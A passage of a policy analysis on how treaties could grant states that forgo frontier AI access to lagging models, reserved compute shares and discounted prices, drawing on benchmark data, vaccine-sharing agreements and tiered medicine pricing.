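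The points here come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. On this scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

| Rule | If progress speeds up | If progress slows | If progress stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | The gap in capability widens | The gap narrows | The gap closes within 12 months |
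| One generation | Depends on what the supplier calls a generation | The same | The recipient stays one generation behind for good |
| 7 points | The recipient waits less time for each model | The recipient waits longer | The recipient stays 7 points behind for good |
| Ceiling | The supplier pulls away faster once it passes the ceiling | The supplier pulls away more slowly | The gap stays as it was, or at zero if the supplier never passed the ceiling |

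A limit set in months needs a start date. If the period starts at general sale, it never starts for a model that stays restricted, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Starting it at first use inside the company is much better for the recipient, but only the company knows that date, so the supplying state would have to make its developers register it.

A ceiling fits the safety argument best, because a model's ability to help design a pathogen doesn't depend on how good the newest model is. But a recipient held to a fixed ceiling falls further behind as the frontier advances. If the parties had set the ceiling at GPT-5's level in August 2025, the recipient would have started level with the frontier and been 12.5 points behind by June 2026, on Epoch AI's figures. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, passed that level in April 2026.

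### Why a generation is a poor unit

The idea that the United States could offer other states models one to three generations old dates from at least 2024. But "generation" is an imprecise measure, because companies number their models as they like. If a generation is a whole number in OpenAI's naming, the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took 29 months and added 24 points, and the model three generations before GPT-5 is GPT-2, from 2019. If decimals count too, the generation from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 took seven weeks and added about 2 points, and the one from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 slightly lowered the score. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 only 12 days apart, and their scores differed by nearly 5 points.

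Drafters could avoid relying on model names by counting each new record on the index as a generation. Epoch AI lists 13 record-setting models between September 2024 and June 2026, or one about every seven and a half weeks. A lag of three generations would then be a little over five months. But the steps between records ranged from 0.3 to 6 points, so the same lag would leave the recipient only slightly behind the frontier at some times and far behind it at others.

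The lead passed from one company to another five times in Epoch AI's list, and 12 times according to Globaia, a website that charts the same index from GPT-4 onwards. One company could therefore have to give a recipient its old model because a competitor had released a new one.

### What a lag costs in capability

If the rule sets the lag in months, the gap is roughly the yearly rate of progress multiplied by the lag in years. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Its earlier estimate was about 15 points a year since April 2024. A six-month lag therefore puts the shared model about 7 points behind the frontier, and a 12-month lag puts it about 14 or 15 points behind. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart.

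Before April 2024 the index rose by only about 8 points a year, so a 12-month lag would have left a recipient about half as far behind. If the lag were set in points instead of months, faster progress would shorten the wait. With a 7-point lag, a recipient would wait ten and a half months at 8 points a year and six months at 14. If progress doubled to 28 points a year, the wait would fall to three months, which might not leave the supplier enough time for testing.

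Progress may already be faster than the trend. Globaia's chart has since shown the frontier at 174, while the trend from Fable 5's score of 162.5 in June would reach only about 169 by the end of November. Epoch AI revises old scores when it adds new tests, which may explain part of the difference.

Epoch AI revises its scores, which is a problem for any clause based on them. GPT-5.5 Pro had 159.4 points in the May data and 161.7 in a later edition, a change equal to about two months of progress. The parties would have to agree on one edition or on a way of recalculating the gap. Epoch AI also scores only models with at least four test results, so a model that a company kept to itself would have no score.

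Fable 5's scores are harder to interpret because some of its tasks are diverted to Opus 4.8. The Decoder reported that this happened in about 8 per cent of the tasks set by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, found that Fable 5 stayed at or near the top of the rankings when testers counted Opus 4.8's answers, but fell significantly when they treated refusals as failures. A supplier could advertise the higher score but argue for the lower one when deciding what it owes under the treaty.

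### Comparison with models anyone can download

A shared model that lags behind the frontier is worth having only if it is better than the open-weight models the recipient could download for free. Epoch AI estimated that between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. Its previous estimate, published in October 2025, was three months.

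The four-month figure uses a lenient definition of catching up. Epoch AI recalculated its index many times with resampled test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. When it required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag was six months. The average gap was 8 points (90 per cent confidence interval 7 to 11), which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. A clause would therefore stop being better than a free download once the shared model was somewhere between four and seven months behind the frontier.

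The two measures differ because matching an older model doesn't show how far the newest has advanced since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) found the same pattern on Artificial Analysis's index. The open-weight GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, but Fable 5 scored 9 points higher.

Release dates show how quickly the value of a clause can change. The table applies a 6-month and a 12-month rule, counted from each model's release, to the models in Epoch AI's list on two dates in 2026. It assumes every model had passed its tests.

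| Date | Best closed model | Under a 6-month rule | Under a 12-month rule | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) | o3 (147.1) | Kimi K2.6 (151.0) |
| 1 August | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) | o3-pro (147.5) | Kimi K3 (157.3) |

In June, the 6-month clause would have given a state a model about 2 points better than the best free one. By August, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the clause would have given it a model about 2 points worse. Both differences are within the index's margin of error, so the state could have downloaded a model about as good for free. The 12-month clause would have given it a model clearly worse than the best free one on both dates, by 4 points in June and 10 in August.

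The measured gap between open and closed models probably understates the real one. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Closed laboratories also don't always release their best models. If the clause counts the lag from a model's first internal use, a recipient might get a model that was never on public sale, so access could still have some value even with a lag of eight or nine months.

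Competition from a rival supplier also limits how far the shared model can lag behind the frontier. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China at around seven months. If the United States shared a model that lagged by more than that, China could offer a more capable one by sharing its newest.

The calculation changes if the treaty also bans the publication of weights. If every developer had stopped publishing them on 1 August 2026, states would have kept Kimi K3, but no better free model would have followed. Under the 12-month clause, states would get a stronger model in March 2027, when GPT-5.4 Pro turned a year old. A year later, on the current trend, the shared model would score about 15 points higher than any free one. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 came mostly from Chinese companies, so the ban would add little to the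 clause's value unless China joined it.

### Cyber defence and the length of the lag

The gap also varies widely between fields, which a single average hides. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. For cyber capabilities, AISI's July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

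The lower and upper estimates come from different kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On one of AISI's cyber ranges, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it tested the models on only a small set of ranges, and it warns against applying either result to other fields.

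Later tests suggest that the gap in cyber didn't keep shrinking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Kimi K3 had come within about 5 points of the frontier on the general index. But according to The Decoder, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested its ability to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser. This may be partly because the frontier jumped in this field. Epoch AI considers Anthropic's Mythos Preview a major advance in writing working exploits, and a recipient whose model predates such a jump loses much more capability than the average rate suggests.

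A supplier has two good reasons to delay sharing a model. It needs time to test the model, and it may want its own banks and power companies to find and fix their security flaws before others can use the model to look for them. The American government's review takes up to 30 days, so two or three months should usually be enough for testing, even if an international body runs further tests. Fixing the flaws could justify a longer delay, because organisations are slow to install patches.

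AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare, when defenders with the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A recipient state whose access lags has less of this time, or none. By AISI's figures, a state with no lag would have four to seven months to prepare. A three-month lag would leave it one to four months, and a six-month lag would leave it one month at most.

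Attackers already have useful open models. In October Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks on users who hadn't yet received the update, for about $1,000 per attack. A ministry defending itself with a model a year older would be worse equipped than a criminal with a modest budget.

An older model can still help. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defence against OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the article thinks he overstates this, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. The incident shows that a defender is better off with an open model than with nothing, but that is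 a low standard for a state that gave up its own programme in return for access.

The supplier thus wants the longest lag in the field where the recipient most needs a short one. A single lag for all uses can't satisfy both, but separate lags might. Tax offices and schools could wait six months for a model without much harm. The recipient's cyber defence agency could get each model at the same time as the supplier's own civilian defenders, under the stricter conditions of tier 2. The supplier's intelligence services may object, since they might want to use the flaws that agency would be trying to fix against the recipient. If the supplier's government gives in to them, it will insist on a longer lag.

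### When the frontier is frozen

An agreement that halts frontier development would also change which models the recipient gets under each rule. Suppose progress had stopped on 9 June 2026 with Fable 5. Under a 12-month rule, the recipient would have had o3 on that day and Fable 5 a year later. Under a 7-point rule, it would have stayed at about the level of GPT-5.2 Pro indefinitely, and under a one-generation rule, it would never have got past Opus 4.8. A state that agrees not to build its own models should therefore prefer a lag measured in months, while a supplier that wants a permanent lead should prefer one measured in points or generations.

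A real freeze would probably be less complete because, as Finke also points out, models still improve under a fixed cap on training compute. If the cap slowed the index's growth to, say, 5 points a year, a 12-month lag would leave the recipient 5 points behind instead of 14 or 15, without any change to the clause.

The gap would open again when the parties raised the cap. Finke envisages the parties raising it in stages as they meet agreed conditions. After each increase, the supplier could train a better model at once, while the recipient waited out the full lag. A large increase after a long freeze might put the recipient further behind than it had ever been. Smaller increases would reduce the gap, as would a rule that shortens the lag for the first model trained under each new cap.

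Open-weight developers would also catch up during a freeze, unless the treaty stopped them from publishing. They might take longer than the present lag of four to seven months, because some rely on distillation and would have no newer models to distil. Once they caught up, the supplier's model would be no better than a free one, and the recipient would need the clause mainly for the computing capacity to run one.

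## Guaranteed quantities: what vaccine agreements show

A treaty can promise a state a recent, vetted model and still deliver very little, because someone has to supply the computing capacity to run it. Governments have faced a similar problem with pandemic vaccines, when companies knew how to make a vaccine but couldn't make enough for everyone at once. Since 2007, governments have negotiated over how to reserve part of the output for countries that would otherwise wait, and the results are evidence of how useful a guaranteed share is.

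A vaccine dose protects only one person, whereas an AI model can serve any number of people and costs almost nothing to copy to another data centre. The scarce resource is inference compute. While part of a chip's capacity is being used for a ministry's query, it can't serve anyone else, and nobody can save an idle hour for later. A treaty that reserved ten copies of a model for a state would therefore not reserve anything scarce. It would have to guarantee a share of computing time, which is more like a share of a vaccine factory's output than a shipment of doses.

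### How Indonesia obtained a promise

For decades, countries had sent flu virus samples to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO), which passed them on to vaccine makers. In late 2006 Indonesia, which bird flu had hit hard, stopped sending them. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) reports that the decision came after an Australian company developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had provided. Indonesia objected that companies in rich countries got the samples free and patented products that the countries of origin couldn't afford. It resumed some sharing in September 2007, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* (Garrett and Fidler, 2007), but the underlying dispute continued.

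Indonesia's bargain resembles an access clause, since a state cooperates on a shared danger and gets part of the resulting product in return. But Indonesia could again stop sending samples at any time. A state that has closed its AI programme and lost its researchers would need years to rebuild the programme, so its bargaining power is greatest before it signs.

The negotiations were unfinished when swine flu spread in 2009. *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* (Fidler, 2010) describes how rich countries placed large advance orders and bought almost all the vaccine that companies could make. The United States pledged in September to donate 10 per cent of its purchases. Six weeks later, with production behind schedule, it postponed the donation until all Americans at risk had access. Australia told its manufacturer, CSL, to meet domestic needs before exporting to the United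 States. Canada had chosen a Canadian supplier because it feared this kind of export restriction.

Manufacturers also donated vaccine, at first without fixed delivery dates. GSK promised 50 million doses, and the WHO planned to cover 10 per cent of the population in 95 eligible countries, according to Pharmaceutical Technology Europe's *GSK donates flu vaccine to the WHO*. Fidler points out that rich governments agreed to donate only after they learned that adults needed one dose instead of two and that the virus was mild. He doubted that a binding global framework would follow.

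### Contracts with the manufacturers

He was too pessimistic about that. In 2011 the WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework. Under it, a company that wants flu viruses with pandemic potential from the WHO's network must sign a contract, the Standard Material Transfer Agreement 2 (SMTA2), promising something in return.

The WHO's 2011 model contract requires makers of vaccines and antivirals to choose at least two of six options. They can donate at least 10 per cent of their pandemic vaccine as they produce it, or reserve at least 10 per cent for the WHO at affordable prices. The other four options cover antiviral drugs and licences for manufacturers in developing countries. A footnote lets the WHO negotiate either percentage between 5 and 20. Disputes that the parties can't settle go to binding arbitration.

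*Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response* (Rawlings, Kim and Huvos, 2026) reports that the WHO had signed 17 of these contracts with vaccine manufacturers by July 2026. They cover about 11 per cent of expected world production, or about 940 million doses in the first year in the best case. All three authors work for the WHO, which runs the programme, and the best case is generous. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* puts world capacity at 8.26 billion doses in the best case but 4.13 billion in a moderate one, and reports that most vaccines against the present bird flu are expected to need two doses per person. At two doses each, the WHO's share in the moderate case would cover about 235 million people, or roughly 3 per cent of the world's population.

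The contracts have two strengths that an access clause could copy. They promise a percentage of production, so the WHO gets more doses if manufacturers expand. They also apply in real time, so a company that has promised 10 per cent must hand over 10 of every 100 doses as it makes them and can't supply its other customers first.

Governments can still stop the vaccine at the border. Rawlings and colleagues acknowledge that national customs and export rules apply to the contracts, and that export restrictions would significantly undermine them. No flu pandemic has occurred since 2011, so nobody knows whether a government would let the promised doses leave during a shortage.

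### COVAX under scarcity

The COVID-19 pandemic tested a supply scheme that had no contracts agreed in advance. COVAX, which the WHO, Gavi and other bodies set up in 2020, pooled money to buy vaccines for participating countries. It aimed to secure 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 and vaccinate 20 per cent of the population, according to *COVID-19 Vaccination in Developing Nations*.

COVAX's early supply deals varied greatly in firmness. *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19* lists an advance purchase agreement for 170 million doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine and an agreement with the Serum Institute of India for 200 million, with options for up to 900 million more. COVAX also had a "memorandum of understanding" for 500 million doses from Johnson & Johnson, a "statement of intent" for 200 million from Sanofi and GSK, and a right of first refusal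 on more than a billion doses of vaccines still in development. Excluding options, the deals described as agreements covered only 370 million doses, less than a fifth of COVAX's target.

Richer countries had meanwhile bought directly from the manufacturers. Countries with 16 per cent of the world's population bought more than half of all doses. In April 2021, India stopped the Serum Institute from exporting any vaccine while the country fought its own outbreak, according to Health Policy Watch's *COVAX vaccines helped avert 2.7 million COVID deaths*. COVAX had expected the institute to be its main supplier. *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity* reports that African countries received 18.2 million of the 66 million doses they had expected from COVAX in the first half of the year.

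By 30 December COVAX had delivered roughly 910 million doses, a third of them that month, according to provisional UNICEF figures in Press Herald's *Covax Facility delivered over 309 million doses in December* (2022). *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity* puts the year's total at 957 million. Both totals are less than half of COVAX's target.

Researchers disagree somewhat about the main cause. *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity* mainly blames richer countries' separate deals. A COVAX statement from September 2021, quoted by Medical Xpress (2021), also listed export bans, slow growth in production and late applications for regulatory approval. An official evaluation published by Gavi found that COVAX lacked market power early in the pandemic and couldn't raise cash immediately in 2020, although it had more than $10 billion in pledges by the end of 2021. These explanations are compatible.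 COVAX had little cash when others were placing their orders, so it ordered late and relied heavily on one factory, in a country whose government then blocked exports.

3ie, a research organisation that took part in the evaluation of COVAX, found that 833 million doses went to the poorer countries that COVAX subsidised, close to the target of 950 million for that group. But many of them arrived late. A year after vaccines became available, high-income countries had fully vaccinated 70 per cent of their people and low-income countries 4 per cent, according to Rawlings and colleagues. COVAX's evaluator, Itad, notes that it had delivered almost 2 billion doses by the time it closed in 2023, which was close to its 2021 figure but about two years late. If a promise sets only an annual quantity, a supplier could keep it by delivering every dose in December.

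### Article 12 of the Pandemic Agreement

The WHO's member states wrote some of these lessons into the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025 ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025). Under Article 12, each participating manufacturer would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of its real-time production of vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic emergency. It would donate at least 10 per cent of its production and reserve the rest of the 20 per cent at affordable prices. Only the donation is a firm minimum, because the reserved share can vary with the manufacturer's "nature and capacity".

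Companies would make these promises in binding contracts with the WHO, as they do under the PIP Framework. Governments promise much less. Under Article 14, each "shall consider setting aside a portion" of its own purchases for countries in difficulty. The parties also recognise that emergency trade measures should be targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary, but this would not clearly rule out an export halt like India's.

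None of this is in force. An annex must first set out how countries share pathogens and who owes what in return. The agreement opens for signature only once the Assembly has adopted the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect, according to *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025) from PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026. In November they recommitted to finishing by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

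One dispute concerns the contracts. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported in July that developed countries want companies to be able to use genetic sequences anonymously. The WHO would then struggle to identify which companies owed it vaccines.

| Arrangement | Quantity | Who makes the promise | What starts delivery | Result under scarcity |
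|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu donations, 2009 | Pledges, including 10% of US purchases | Governments and companies | The donor's decision | The US postponed its donation |
| PIP Framework, 2011 | About 11% of expected world output | Companies | Production of pandemic flu vaccine | Untested |
| COVAX, 2020–21 | A target of 2 billion doses | Companies, with varying firmness; donor governments | Production and regulatory approval | Less than half arrived by the end of 2021 |
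| Pandemic Agreement, Article 12 | A target of 20% of output, at least half of it donated | Participating companies | A pandemic emergency | Not in force |

### Measuring a share of computing power

An access clause could copy the percentage and the real-time rule, but it would have to define carefully what the percentage is measured against. A company can use many of the same chips for training one week and inference the next. If it promised 5 per cent of its inference capacity and then moved a third of those chips to a training run, the recipients would lose a third of their capacity without the company breaking its promise. Promising a smaller percentage of all its AI chips, whatever their current use, would prevent this.

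The clause also needs to specify when the capacity is available. A company could meet a monthly average of 2.5 per cent by offering 7.5 per cent for eight hours each night and nothing during the day. Requiring 2.5 per cent in every hour would prevent this, although recipients in distant time zones might gladly trade some hours with the company's own customers.

At peak demand, the fairest simple rule is an equal cut. If a power failure removes 30 per cent of a company's capacity, the reserved share also shrinks by 30 per cent and no more. The clause would have to place that share ahead of later commercial contracts. If production of GSK's pandemic flu vaccine fell short, the order of priority in its contracts would matter as much as the quantities. The company says it has reserved 85 million doses for 12 European countries, on top of contracts with the United States, Canada and the WHO.

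The receiving state would need both reserved machines and permission to run the model on them. The machines may belong to a cloud provider such as Amazon and the model to another company, so both companies would often have to sign. The supplying state would also have to sign, because the Indian export stop showed that a contract with a supplier doesn't restrain the supplier's government.

### Dividing the share

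Suppose that companies in the supplying states operate 12 million H100-equivalents and reserve 2.5 per cent, or 300,000, for 30 restraining states with a combined population of 1.5 billion. These figures are invented, but 12 million is plausible given Stanford HAI's estimate of 17.1 million worldwide. The table shows how many H100-equivalents three of the restraining states would receive. The last column uses the formula in Forethought's draft for dividing equity.

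| State | Equal quotas | By population | Half equally, half by population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million people | 10,000 | 60,000 | 35,000 |
| 50 million people | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 million people | 10,000 | 200 | 5,100 |

If every state gets the same quota, the smallest state has 300 times as much computing power per person as the largest. Allocating chips by population removes that difference but leaves the smallest state with 200 chips, which may be too few in an emergency such as a cyberattack on its hospitals.

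Suppose each chip produces 500 tokens (word fragments) per second. Dividing the supply by population would give everyone about 8,600 tokens a day, while giving every state an equal quota would leave people in the largest state with about 1,400 each. A larger model might produce far fewer tokens on the same chips, so an upgrade could reduce the number of answers a state receives. Recipients should therefore be free to run a smaller vetted model for routine work.

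The choice of formula also affects who joins. A few very populous states raise the average population, so most states fall below it, and a conference with one vote per state would probably favour equal quotas. But a populous state is more likely to be capable of building a frontier model, and suppliers would most want its promise not to build one. The mixed formula is a reasonable compromise, particularly if states return capacity they can't use.

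Another formula in the vaccine agreements is to allocate by public health risk and need. The WHO can compare infection rates, but no similar measure exists of a country's need for AI. Need would therefore work better for allocating a small emergency reserve than for allocating general access.

### A specimen clause

Like the tier schedule, this clause is an illustration with placeholder figures.

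1. Share: Each company that operates AI chips under the supplying state's jurisdiction, above an agreed minimum, shall reserve 2.5 per cent of its total AI computing capacity to run vetted models for restraining states in good standing.
2. Measurement: An independent auditor shall count this capacity every quarter in H100-equivalents, including chips used for training. The parties shall review the percentage every two years.
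3. Peak demand: The share shall be available in every hour. If capacity fails, a company may reduce the share only in proportion to its total loss.
4. Contracts: The owners of the machines and of the models shall sign binding contracts with the treaty's agency, with arbitration of disputes. The supplying state shall require them by law to sign, and shall not use export controls to interrupt the share except under the treaty's rules on suspension.
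5. Division: The agency shall keep a tenth of the share for emergencies and divide the rest half equally and half by population. Unused capacity shall go to other recipients first and then back to the company.
6. Start: The limits on the restraining state's training and the supply of capacity shall begin on the same day.

The last paragraph borrows from Article 12, under which all parts of the pathogen system must come into operation simultaneously.

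### Where the analogy fails

Vaccine companies need virus samples from the WHO, and a company that refuses to sign an SMTA2 is not entitled to them. A state that promises not to build its own frontier models gives AI companies nothing comparable. Its promise mainly benefits the security of the supplying state, which would therefore have to either compel its companies to reserve capacity or pay them to do so. The European Commission pays vaccine companies to reserve capacity for up to 325 million doses a year and keep factories ready, according to Zawya's *EU secures vaccine deals with Pfizer and others for future pandemic*.

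Demand for vaccines also differs from demand for computing power, because each person needs only a few doses. Gavi's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* records that supply eventually stopped being the constraint as demand waned. Demand for computing power has no obvious ceiling, so recipients can't count on the shortage ending. They also can't stockpile access. A vaccinated person stays protected for a while after deliveries stop, but a tax office that depends on an API loses the service as soon as access is cut off.

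Governments also had a selfish reason to share vaccines, because infections abroad produce new variants that cross borders. Rawlings and colleagues cite modelling in which equal sharing would have reduced infections in rich countries by 15 per cent over the first six months. Rich countries still bought for themselves first. A state that supplies AI to run another country's tax office has less to gain from sharing than those countries did, so it would probably be more tempted to take the capacity back in a shortage.

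A share of computing power is in one respect easier to enforce than a share of vaccines. The PIP contracts remain untested after 15 years because there has been no influenza pandemic, whereas delivery under an access clause would not depend on an emergency. Recipients could measure the capacity they received from the first day, and a state that was closing its own programme in stages could halt the closure if the supply fell short.

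## Price: what tiered medicine prices and licences show

A state with reserved computing capacity still has to pay to use it. Forethought proposed "cheap" access in its summary, but none of the draft treaties contains a price or a way to calculate one. Drug companies and governments have argued over a similar problem for more than 25 years. The problem is similar because a new medicine, like an AI model, usually costs a great deal to develop and far less to produce.

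### Why a seller might charge poorer buyers less

Differential pricing means charging poorer buyers less for the same product, and it can increase the seller's profit. Suppose a company has already trained a model and charges $20 per million tokens, while chips and electricity cost it $1. If a poor state can pay only $2, selling at that price still earns the company $1 per million tokens towards the cost of training. Any price above the running cost helps to cover that fixed cost, as long as the customers who can afford $20 keep paying it.

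Resale can erase the company's profit from the discount. Suppose the state buys a trillion tokens a month at $2 per million, and they cost $1 per million to run. The company makes $1 million a month. But every million tokens that reach a customer who would have paid $20 cost the company $19 in lost profit. Once such customers get just over 5 per cent of the discounted tokens, the company would have been better off refusing the deal. In general, the discount is profitable only while (p − c) × q is greater than (P − c) × r, where P is the normal price, p the discounted price, c the running cost, q the quantity sold at a discount, and r the part of q that replaces full-price sales.

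In *Differential pricing for pharmaceuticals* (2003), the economists Danzon and Towse call tiered pricing the "second best" efficient way to pay for drug research that benefits the whole world. They name two practices that undermine it. One is parallel trade, in which dealers buy a drug where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive. The other is external referencing, in which a richer country bases its own price on what a poorer one pays. Suerie Moon, who studies global health, adds that the seller needs real power over the price, for example through a patent.

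Companies don't reliably charge poorer countries less when left to themselves. Danzon (2018) found only limited evidence on this, and that evidence showed a weak link between drug prices and national income per head.

Serving a poor state at a discount is also cheap only while the supplier has spare chips. When every chip is busy, serving that state means turning away a customer who would have paid $20, so the discount costs the supplier much more than the electricity.

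### What competition did to HIV drug prices

In 2000, the companies that held the patents charged more than $10,000 per patient for a year of the standard three-drug HIV treatment. In early 2001, the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a generic version for about $350. In *A win-win solution?*, Moon, Jambert and colleagues (2011) studied tiered prices for HIV drugs and several other medicines and vaccines. They concluded that competition was better than tiered pricing at bringing prices down to the lowest sustainable level.

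In Erickson's (2018) literature summary, critics accept tiered pricing mainly where the market is small and few generic manufacturers compete. Other scholars she cites argue that both poor countries and drug companies do better under tiered prices than under one uniform price. Both views can be right, since a discount from a monopolist is better than no discount but usually worse than having a second producer.

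Gilead charges $28,000 a year in the United States for lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV. The medical charity MSF (2026) cites estimates that it costs less than $40 to produce. Generic versions at $40 should reach some poorer countries in 2027.

### The countries that licences leave out

A patent holder can also let other manufacturers make its drug for a list of countries. The UN-backed Medicines Patent Pool negotiates these licences and passes them on to generic manufacturers. Gilead bypassed the pool for its HIV drug lenacapavir and signed royalty-free licences with six manufacturers. According to BioSpace's *Gilead Partners With Generics Developers to Provide HIV Drug to Low-Income Countries*, Gilead also promised to supply its own product at no profit until the manufacturers could meet demand.

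The licences cover 120 countries but exclude Brazil, China, Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Argentina and Peru, among others. The South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, objects that Gilead alone decides who can be treated. Moon writes that voluntary licences almost never include the largest middle-income markets, presumably because companies hope to charge higher prices there.

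Brazil, Argentina, Mexico and Peru all hosted clinical trials that led to the drug's approval, but this didn't get them the generic price. MSF reports that one of Gilead's patents in Brazil could last until 2034 and another until 2037, although the later one may be open to challenge. A state that agrees to give up its own frontier AI programme should therefore get the price of access in writing before closing it.

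A similar list for AI would leave out states such as Brazil and Mexico. The supplying state's government would value their promises not to build their own models more than a very poor country's, but the companies would want to charge these states full price. The government would therefore have to pay for a discount or force the companies to give one.

### What happens when a country outgrows the discount

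Gavi asks poorer countries to pay part of the cost of their vaccines, and donors cover the rest. Countries in the lowest tier generally pay $0.20 per dose, with no annual increase, while those in the next tier pay a rising share of the price. In December 2024, Gavi's board approved a 2026 income limit for support of $2,300 per head, according to Immunization Economics' *Updated eligibility and transition and co-financing policies for Gavi 6.0*.

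Once a country's income is above the limit and it pays at least 35 per cent of the cost, Gavi phases out its support over eight years. A Gavi board paper proposed 12 years for small island states. After the phase-out, a country gets no new financial support, though it can still buy vaccines through UNICEF.

Phasing out discounts slowly would suit AI. If the price suddenly rose from $2 to $20 per million tokens, a tax office might have to switch the system off. If the same increase were spread over eight years, the price would rise by $2.25 a year, and falling market prices might cancel that out.

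But rising income is a poor reason to end the discount altogether. A richer country needs less help buying vaccines, but its promise not to build frontier models becomes more valuable to the supplier because it can now afford to build them. Charging the full commercial rate would remove the country's reward for keeping that promise just as keeping it began to require a sacrifice.

### Why the export licence has hardly been used

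Governments can respond to high drug prices by issuing a compulsory licence, which allows a manufacturer to make a patented drug without the patent holder's consent. The World Trade Organization's patent agreement, known as TRIPS, originally required such production to serve mainly the domestic market, so compulsory licences didn't help countries without drug factories. A 2003 decision waived that rule for exports to those countries. The waiver became permanent as Article 31bis, which took effect on 23 January 2017, according to Knowledge Portal.

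Igbokwe and Tosato (2023) found that this mechanism had succeeded only once. In 2008 the Canadian company Apotex shipped 7 million doses of an HIV drug to Rwanda (Weber and Mills 2010, *A one-time-only combination*). IP-Watch (2008) reported that the process took four years and that the shipment would treat about 21,000 people for a year. Apotex said it wouldn't try again because it took a long procedure to get a single licence covering one drug and one country (IP-Watch 2009).

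A timeline published by KEI, a group that campaigns on intellectual property, suggests that the Canadian procedure was faster than it appears. Apotex submitted its drug for review in December 2005, before any country had asked for it. After Rwanda notified the WTO of its needs, the remaining steps took just over two months. Even so, no manufacturer found the procedure attractive enough to repeat. The possibility of a compulsory licence may still help governments negotiate, but the procedure's record suggests that a discount should apply automatically, without a new application for each model and ministry.

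A compulsory licence would also achieve less for AI than for medicines. A patent discloses the invention, so a competent chemist can often copy the drug, but the developer of a closed model keeps its weights secret. A state without the weights can't run the model, even if it has a licence. Open-weight models are closer to generic drugs, because several companies can host the same model and compete on price.

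### What a trillion tokens cost

AI companies publish prices per million tokens, with separate rates for input (what the user sends) and output (what the model writes). If a state had five million users who each received 200,000 output tokens a month, they would use one trillion output tokens a month in total. Anthropic's *Pricing* equates one token with about three-quarters of an English word, so each user would get about 5,000 words a day.

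The table shows what those tokens would cost at list price. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives the figures for the newest closed models, and OpenAI gives those for Luna. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists the September prices for V4 Pro, and Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more* gives the August price for Kimi K3.

| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens | Monthly bill |
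|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | $40 | $40 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | $40 | $40 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $20 | $20 million |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, from December | Closed | $20 | $20 million |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $15 | $15 million |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Closed | $10 | $10 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, peak hours | Open | $3.96 | $4 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, other hours | Open | $1.98 | $2 million |
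| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | $0.50 | $0.5 million |

Input would add to these bills. Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026) uses an example with five input tokens for every output token. At that ratio, a state using Opus 5.5 would pay another $20 million for input, before any savings from reusing stored text or from Anthropic's half-price rate for jobs that can wait. The same letter also takes more tokens in some languages than in others, so two states can pay different amounts for it.

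At a tenth of the list price, the monthly output bill for Opus 5.5 would fall from $20 million to $2 million. DeepSeek charges anyone almost exactly the same for V4 Pro outside peak hours, so the discount would be worth having only if Opus 5.5 did the work better.

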